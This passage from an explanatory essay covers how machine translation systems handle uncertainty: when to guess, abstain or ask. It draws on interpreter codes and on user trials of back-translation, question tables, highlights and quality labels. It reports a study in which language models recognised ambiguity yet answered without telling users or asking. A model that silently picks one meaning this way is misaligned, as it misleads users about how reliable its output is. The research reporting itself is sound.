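Under the rule, the system would guess, since 60 per cent is above the threshold of 50. A vaguer answer is better than either option the rule allows. In the neighbour's note, the system could write "please bring the Frumsel (some object) into the house", which tells the reader everything that can be learned from the sentence. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* mentions related work on classifiers that give a less specific answer instead of none.

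A marked gap may also be worth more or less than 0. If it is worth g points, the threshold becomes (c + g) / (1 + c). With c at 4, a copied word that the reader can easily look up might be worth 0.5 points, which would raise the threshold from 80 to 90 per cent. In an emergency with no other translator, a gap might be worth −1 point, which would lower the threshold to 60 per cent. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes abstention as handing the case on to a human expert, a more powerful model or a further round of data collection. Refusing is worth much less when none of these is available.

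Annotation also changes the calculation. "Fried char (uncertain; the menu has *Saibling*)" gives the diner the guess and the original word to show the waiter. If the diner notices the warning and acts on it, a wrong guess does less harm, so c falls and the system can guess more often.

The rule depends on a reliable value for p, but a model's confidence is a poor guide to which of its words are wrong. A cautious designer would therefore set the threshold higher than the rule gives, at least where mistakes are serious.

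### Asking the person who knows

When a system doesn't understand something, it can ask. Suppose that asking loses 0.2 points for the time and annoyance it causes, and that the answer leads to a correct translation 95 per cent of the time. With c at 4, asking scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 − 0.2 = 0.55 on average. That is better than leaving a gap, and better than guessing unless the guess is more than 91 per cent likely to be right.

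Asking the sender before translating can also prevent errors that the sender would not notice and so could not correct. The tenant whose *Schloss* reached the landlord as "castle" never saw the error. If the system had first asked in German whether the tenant meant a lock or a castle, the tenant could have answered without knowing any English.

Asking users for clarification predates neural translation. *A Robust and Efficient Three-Layered Dialogue Component for a Speech-to-Speech Translation System* describes part of VERBMOBIL, a German speech translation project of the 1990s. If processing broke down, the system had to start a clarification dialogue with its users. Such a system could detect when its analysis had failed. A neural decoder rarely breaks down this way, so its designers have to supply another signal for when to ask.

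*Active Error Detection and Resolution for Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Prasad, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) describes a Raytheon BBN system for English and Iraqi Arabic. It looked for unknown names and terms, words with more than one sense, words that sound alike, and idioms. It then tried to resolve each problem in a short dialogue with the speaker. In conversations designed to provoke these errors, it resolved 47 per cent of them.

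*Can You Give Me Another Word for Hyperbaric?* describes a similar system built by the research institute SRI. The system located the part of the utterance that it had probably got wrong, asked only about that part, and merged the answer into the original sentence before translating it. This is easier for the speaker than repeating everything, which might well produce the same error again.

A commercial version appeared in March 2025. The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025) reports that the feature, Clarify, asks users about details such as multiple meanings, gender, names, numbers, idioms and abbreviations, then adapts the translation to their answers. DeepL's product page, *Clarify*, mentions only translation between English and German.

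DeepL's *How we made Clarify* describes some of the difficulties of asking users questions. When an English text about a doctor is translated into German, several words may depend on the doctor's gender, so the system has to group its questions to avoid asking about the same person repeatedly. Users also do not want all the questions at the end of a long text. The first prototypes took 20 seconds to produce questions, compared with about two seconds in the released version. Testing the prototypes helped the team find needless questions and missing ones, but the article does not give the rate of either.

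A user can see from Clarify's questions which ambiguities the system found, but any that it missed look the same as unambiguous text. One of the developers therefore goes too far when he says that seeing the questions now lets him be confident a text has no ambiguities.

Clarify is also more useful to writers than to readers. A writer knows whether the doctor is a woman, but someone translating a letter from a stranger may not, and the person who received the neighbour's note can't explain what a Frumsel is. Google takes a different approach for readers, described in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026). Google Translate will offer alternative translations, especially of idioms, with advice on when to use each. It also has buttons for getting an explanation and asking follow-up questions, but users have to think of pressing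 them, and they have no reason to when a wrong translation reads fluently.

### Will an LLM ask or decline by itself?

Chatbots seem well suited to asking for clarification because they can do it in ordinary language, but the evidence on whether they ask comes mostly from tasks other than translation. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave LLMs ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The models often recognised ambiguity when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, they overwhelmingly answered without seeking clarification. They were even less likely to ask when given retrieved documents.

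If translation is similar, a model may recognise that *Schloss* is ambiguous and still pick one meaning without telling the user. The dictionary lookups that help with new words might also make the model ask fewer questions.

Models can use the answers to clarifying questions. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) tested GPT-3 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 on ambiguous inputs, with and without a clarifying question and its answer. The exchange generally helped across a range of tasks, including translation. LLaMA-2 still translated poorly after clarification, which the paper attributes to too little multilingual training. The chat-tuned version of LLaMA-2 was not consistently better than the other version at using the answers.

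There is less evidence on translation systems that refuse some inputs and translate others. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes an LLM system for long documents that follows fixed rules when something goes wrong, such as switching to another model. The paper notes that a system could instead learn when to accept a translation, retry or abstain, but it reports no training or tests of such a system.

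A translation system may not need to be trained to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such training with a simple confidence threshold applied from outside the model. It found that the trained models' apparent advantage came largely from better answers and little from better decisions about when to abstain. If this holds for translation, the external threshold has a practical advantage, because a hospital and a restaurant could use the same model with different thresholds.

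### What human interpreters do

Professional codes are clearer than most machine translation benchmarks about what to do with an unknown word. The *Code of Ethics* of TAJIT, an association of court interpreters in Texas, states that "guessing must be avoided" and requires members to ask when they do not hear or understand something. It also tells them to keep culturally bound terms that have no direct equivalent in English, so copying is sometimes the correct professional response.

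Similar guidance applies in health care. Children's Health Queensland's *Common terminology and general information for interpreters and translators* asks anyone unsure of a speech-pathology term to get an explanation before translating it. In the United States, NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, part of a draft revision of the national code for health interpreters, suggests having the medical provider spell the name of an unfamiliar drug.

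The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics Commentary* (2020) requires translators to add and omit nothing, though it also rejects word-for-word translation. The Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) requires court interpreters to render even obscene or incoherent speech, so an interpreter who refused to repeat the complaint about the file would violate it.

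But the same code lets interpreters say when they cannot understand or express a word, as long as they make clear that they are speaking for themselves. They can also ask for a short recess to study unfamiliar terminology. NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) gives wording for a clarification request, addressed to everyone present, that begins "I, the interpreter, did not understand".

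Putting guesses in a separate note could settle much of the dispute over LLM translators. The North Korea example is objectionable because the addition is inside the translation, where readers take it for the author's words. The same guess in a note ("'its' probably refers to North Korea") would not mislead them. A system with one field for the translation and another for notes could give customers clean text and still flag uncertainty, and evaluators could score the two fields separately.

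The comparison with interpreters has limits. The codes set out what interpreters should do, but don't show how often they guess in practice. Interpreters can also ask the speaker to clarify, which a system translating a web page cannot do.

Even for human interpreters, the right response depends on what help is available. According to NCIHC's draft, a Spanish interpreter asked to work in Portuguese because it is "close enough" should say that the patient needs a qualified Portuguese interpreter. An interpreter who is unfamiliar with a patient's regional variety should ask whether someone more skilled is available. If nobody is, the interpreter should warn everyone that more questions than usual may be necessary, and then continue.

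## Which warnings help people who cannot check the translation?

Many warnings about translation errors are of little use to someone who can read only one of the two texts. In one trial, English speakers with little or no Spanish were best at judging translations when they could see in English what the Spanish said. Marks on the Spanish words helped them much less. In another trial, a simple quality label improved physicians' decisions overall, but translating the output back into English exposed more of the dangerous errors.

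Suppose an English speaker wants to send the instruction "Take one tablet twice a day with food", but the Spanish translation means twice a *week*. The entries in this table are invented examples of each warning working as intended.

| Warning | What the sender sees |
|---|---|
| Quality score or label | "The translation retains most of the meaning." |
| Highlighted words | The Spanish sentence, with *semana* in red |
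| Written explanation | "The translation gets the frequency wrong. It says twice a week." |
| Back-translation | "Take one tablet twice a week with food." |
| Question table | "How often should I take it?" Original: twice a day. Translation: twice a week. |

The first three warnings contain an assessment of the translation, which the sender has to decide whether to believe, while the last two require the sender to make the assessment.

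### Is it safe to share with a neighbour?

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared all of these except the quality score. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. The participants imagined wanting to pass on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, they saw the English and a Spanish translation, and decided whether the translation was safe to share or needed checking by someone bilingual. They then saw feedback on the translation and decided again. Each participant saw only one kind of feedback across all 20 sentences.

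Five bilingual annotators had judged the translations beforehand. Ten were safe to share, including five with harmless flaws such as a misspelling, and ten needed checking.

| Feedback | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
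| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The last two columns are shares of all the decisions in each group. Ki and colleagues call a change from right to wrong over-reliance, because the person has followed the feedback into a mistake. Every kind of feedback except the highlights improved accuracy significantly. (The paper also gives gains of 9, 19 and 16 per cent for the other three, but these are relative to the starting accuracy, not percentage points.)

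The question table had the highest final accuracy, but its users were already more accurate before they saw any feedback. Back-translation produced a slightly larger gain (11.3 points against 10.6), and its final accuracy was not significantly different from the question table's. Back-translation was also much quicker to generate.

The written explanations came from Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024. According to the counts in the paper's appendix, participants who saw them corrected as many wrong decisions as those who saw the question table or the back-translation, about 68 out of 360 in each group. But they also changed 48 right decisions to wrong ones, compared with 28 for the question table and 26 for back-translation. Someone who can't read Spanish can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Participants still rated the explanations as helpful as the other two kinds of feedback.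 One wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." A current model would presumably write better explanations, which might change the ranking, but users still couldn't check them.

The highlights marked Spanish words, which was a more basic problem. Two participants complained that the marks were of little use to someone who doesn't know the language. The highlights group also reported the most mental effort, at 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the other groups averaged about 4.

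No group looked at the translations a second time without feedback, so part of each gain could come from reconsidering the translation. The comparison between kinds of feedback is therefore more reliable than the size of any one gain.

It also matters which decisions improved:

| Feedback | Good translations shared | Faulty translations held back |
|---|---|---|
| None (all groups) | 73% | 51% |
| Error highlights | 75% | 55% |
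| Written explanation | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 81% | 62% |
| Question table | 85% | 69% |

Without feedback, people caught faulty translations about as often as they would have by tossing a coin. Even with the question table, they would have sent 31 per cent of the faulty translations to the neighbour.

### How a program builds the question table

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, describe the method behind the table:

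1. A language model lists the separate facts in the source sentence. A second program discards any that contradict the sentence.
2. Another language model writes questions about the sentence, using these facts as a guide.
3. A translation system translates the output back into the source language.
4. The model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
5. The program compares the answers.

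The comparison can also give a single score, which is the average similarity of the answers:

AskQE = (1/N) × Σ D(answer from source, answer from back-translation)

Here N is the number of questions and D measures the similarity of two answers. Suppose the questions are how many tablets to take, how often, and with what. If D is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones, the score is 2/3, because only the frequency has changed. The translation sounds mostly right from the score alone, but the table shows that the patient would take the medicine twice a week.

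Ki and colleagues had the model answer from the back-translation rather than directly from the Spanish because models answered questions about English more reliably. A mismatch was therefore more likely to reflect a translation error.

They tested the method on biomedical translations with natural errors, which professional translators had marked. A program used the scores to accept or reject each translation. Its decisions matched those based on the translators' marks 75.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent when it used the similarity between the source and the back-translation, and 59.6 to 63.8 per cent when it used ordinary quality estimators. The test was a simulation without human users. The average scores were close together, at 0.74 for translations without errors and 0.69 for those with critical errors, so a single score is weak evidence of whether a translation has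 a critical error.

The method has trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small", and can miss anything that no question covers. The table in the neighbour experiment had an average of 2.65 questions per sentence, all about the source, so an invented detail would show up only if it changed one of the answers. The purchase on Tmall might well go unnoticed, since the answer to "What did the speaker get?" would still be "a TV box".

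The program does some of the comparing, which may be an advantage over a plain back-translation. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people saw source texts side by side with translations. Some translations were easy to read, and the researchers had revised others to keep more of the source. People rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories, but not reliably for difficult literary and philosophical prose. Overall ratings don't show whether people spotted each loss, but these results suggest that showing two texts side by side is not enough when the texts are hard.

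A table of facts also fits what senders care about. In the study of spoken requests by Attanasio and colleagues, the reader's answers predicted the sender's final rating especially well when the translation was already good. Among the best third of translations, the sender's rating was about 3 points higher on the five-point scale at the best question score than at the worst. For the bilingual checker's overall score, the difference was 0.3. But people answered the questions and checked the answers, so the result doesn't show that an automatic table would do as well.

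### Physicians and discharge instructions

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared the quality score, which the neighbour experiment left out, with back-translation in a setting where errors can be fatal. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, with Chinese translations by Google Translate, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese.

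They first did this without help. Then 30 of them saw a quality label and 35 saw a back-translation, also by Google. To create the labels, the researchers converted scores from an automatic quality estimator into three statements: the translation's meaning was consistent with the source, it retained most of the source's meaning, or it preserved only some of that meaning and missed significant parts.

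The main measure rewards people for being confident when they are right and penalises them for being confident when they are wrong:

Confidence-weighted accuracy = (1/S) × Σ ± c/5

S is the number of sentences and c is the physician's confidence from 1 to 5, positive for a correct decision and negative for an incorrect one. The average rose from 11.2% to 19.6% with the quality label. With back-translation it rose from 7.9% to 8.6%, which was not significant.

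On the dangerous sentences, the order reversed. These are some of the examples in the paper:

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the Chinese translation | Correct with back-translation | Correct with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Draining the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
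| Epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The labels explain much of this. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the translations to pose at least a moderate risk. The quality estimator labelled two of the nine as consistent with the source and five as retaining most of the meaning. A physician who reads "most of the meaning" can't tell whether the missing part is a pleasantry or a dose, but a back-translation may show the dose.

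Physicians who used back-translation judged good translations less accurately and less confidently than those who saw quality labels, perhaps because the second translation added its own errors. They also had less confidence in the tool afterwards, at 1.6 out of 5 compared with 2.6 for the quality label. A hospital that asked its staff would probably choose the quality label, even though it let more dangerous errors through.

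### More confidence, but no better translation

An earlier trial seems to contradict these results. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote messages for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, using a system that translated into Czech or Estonian. They could reword their English as often as they liked before submitting. Depending on the task, they saw a back-translation, highlights on doubtful words, suggested paraphrases, some combination of these, or no help. Native speakers then rated the 2,486 submitted translations.

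Back-translation raised people's confidence in the translation by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly change its quality. Paraphrases also raised confidence, and may have slightly lowered quality.

People's confidence was generally a poor guide to overall quality, with a correlation of only 0.14. They were about as confident in a fast Czech system as in a slower, better one, possibly because the quick replies encouraged them to try more wordings.

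### Why the trials disagree

The trials measured different things. The physicians and the neighbours had to accept or reject a finished translation, so noticing an error was enough. The people filling in web forms also had to fix the error by rewording the English so that the system would translate it better. One of them wrote "I teach my son English", and the system translated "English" as the Czech for "Englishman". Changing "English" to "English language" solved the problem. Another replaced "my ID has expired" with "my ID is out of date", and the Czech got worse.

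The drafts show how rewording can use up its own benefit. When people with only a back-translation changed a message, the Czech or Estonian matched their English better by 0.33 points on average. But the English matched the intended message less well by 0.24 points. The net improvement was small and not statistically significant. (The raters may have been strict here, and counted harmless changes of wording as changes of meaning.)

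The web-form translations were also good from the start, averaging about 4.2 out of 5, so back-translation had few faults to reveal and there was little room for improvement. A rise in confidence is reasonable if most translations are fine, but the weak correlation suggests that people could not tell which ones were faulty. In the other two trials, about half the translations were faulty.

The type of error and the user's knowledge probably matter too. A wrong drug or dose often stands out in a back-translation, especially to a physician who knows what the instruction should say. A Czech preposition that sounds wrong may not show up in the English at all. No trial varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

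### How a back-translation can hide an error

The basic weakness of back-translation is that it can reproduce the original sentence even when the translation is wrong. The system translated the German tenant's message about a jammed lock, *Das Schloss klemmt*, as "The castle is stuck." If the tenant had asked for a back-translation, the system could well have returned *Das Schloss klemmt*, since *Schloss* means both "lock" and "castle". The tenant would have seen a perfect match and sent the message.

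Literal translations of idioms can also pass a round-trip check, because translating them back restores the original wording. If a system translates "got cold feet" into Spanish using *pies fríos*, the natural English translation of that is "cold feet". *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking operator manuals for farm machinery, mentions early research in which "tit for tat" came back perfect from a bad translation. That research also found almost no correlation between automatic scores for the translation and for the round trip. Text that the system leaves untranslated can come back perfect too.

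Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. In the earlier example, "mug" was translated correctly and became "beaker" only when it was translated back.

Question tables have the same weakness. Ki and colleagues argue that a good translation system is unlikely to hide errors when it translates back into the source language, and that at worst it will add errors and make users too cautious. That is plausible for a changed number or a missing phrase, but not for *Schloss* or *pies fríos*. If the back-translation is identical to the source, every pair of answers should match, and the table would not reveal the error.

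The neighbour experiment largely avoided this problem. Its Spanish sentences were human translations into which GPT-4o had inserted errors, and in nine of the ten faulty sentences, an error altered, omitted or added something important. A valid Spanish word with the wrong meaning is easy to translate back into English, which exposes the error. An error that a system makes by itself may be harder to see, particularly if the same system translates the text back and repeats the mistake in reverse.

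This suggests that back-translation should reveal hallucinations well, although none of these trials tested hallucinations separately. If a system renders a message about mobile phones as a remark about friendly hotel staff, the back-translation will probably mention hotel staff, and the sender will notice the error immediately. Back-translation is probably weakest on ambiguous words and idioms, where a translation can be wrong even though each word is a possible equivalent of the original.

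Round-trip translation has a mixed record as an automatic score. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, found it a poor predictor of how good the free online systems of the time were, and of whether a given text would translate well. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) had more success with English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. In 3,000 items chosen to include many risky ones, overlap between the original and the back-translated Pali ranked a translation with a major error as more suspicious than one without a major error 82 per cent of the time. A reviewer who read only the most suspicious fifth would have found 67 per cent of the major errors. The paper treats the method only as supporting evidence, because it added little to cheaper signals and needed extra LLM calls.

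If a sender asks a chatbot to translate its output back in the same conversation, the model still has access to the original message and may copy it instead of translating the output. Using a new conversation or a different system gives a fairer test.

### Can better highlights help?

One option is to highlight words in the source text, which the user can read. *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (Sible and Chiang, 2025) describes a web app that does this for English-to-German translation. The app highlights a source word and offers alternatives if a slight change in the model's internal representation of that word would change the probability of the translation a lot. In one example, it highlighted "blooming", which the system had wrongly translated as a verb, and suggested "blossoming" and "flowering".

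This is more practical for a sender than marks on the German, because it points to something the sender can change. But the detection is weak. The best F1 score for finding mistranslated words was 0.19, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 for two older methods, so the app must miss many errors, raise many false alarms, or both. Sible and Chiang did not test the app with users.

The web-form trial had already included highlights on the English words, and they didn't help there either. Its detector was also poor, with F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.37 for finding badly translated words in the three systems tested. Highlighting words in a language the user can read is therefore not enough if the highlights are often wrong.

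Accurate highlights may not be enough either. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gave highlights to 42 professional editors who were correcting machine translations. How much the highlights helped depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed. Highlights made by people had only modestly different effects from automatic ones. This is a reason to doubt that better detection alone would make highlights useful, although the editors could read the translations and the result may not carry over to people who can't.

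### What changes when errors are rare

Half the translations in the neighbour experiment were faulty, and so were 13 of the 28 that the physicians saw. Faulty translations are ordinarily much rarer. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Google Translate on discharge instructions, in which errors posed a risk of significant harm in 2 per cent of Spanish sentences and 8 per cent of Chinese sentences.

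Suppose that 20 of 1,000 translations are faulty, and that people decide as they did in the neighbour experiment:

| | No feedback | Question table |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty translations held back | 10 | 14 |
| Faulty translations shared | 10 | 6 |
| Good translations held back | 262 | 149 |

The table would still help, since people would share fewer faulty translations and hold back fewer good ones. But only about one in twelve of the translations they held back would be faulty, for the same reason that most detectors' flags are false alarms. A bilingual colleague who had to review 163 sentences to find 14 errors might not keep doing it for long. Senders might also become less careful once they noticed that most translations were fine, so the real number of shared errors could be higher.

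The neighbour experiment used one pair of languages with plenty of training text. For a language with little, such as Dinka, the translation back into English may itself contain invented text. A sender would then see a mismatch and hold the message back, which is usually the right decision, but would learn little about how to improve the message.

### Readers have fewer checks than senders

Back-translation works for senders because they know what the message was supposed to say. Someone reading a Spanish letter in English translation could not use a back-translation, because it would be in Spanish. Ki and colleagues point this out and note that a question table for readers would need a different design.

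Highlights might work better for readers than for senders, because readers can understand the marked words. They could treat a marked dose or date as doubtful and ask someone about it. None of these trials tested this with people who could read only the translation.

Readers can also compare translations from different systems. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) describes research in which people used several tools to understand the errors in each output and improve their comprehension. It also cites evidence that people who know only one of the languages can interpret and even revise machine translations if they have background knowledge or a choice of possible translations. This fits the earlier finding that a second system trained on different data often translated a sentence well when the first had hallucinated. If two unrelated systems give a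 letter different meanings, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may translate the same idiom literally.

Current products offer some help but few direct warnings. DeepL's Clarify might have caught the ambiguity in *Schloss*. Google Translate's explanations are closer to the written ones in the neighbour experiment, so users may believe them too readily. Back-translation needs no special feature, and Mehandru and colleagues suggest that people use it routinely partly because translation interfaces let them reverse the direction with one click.
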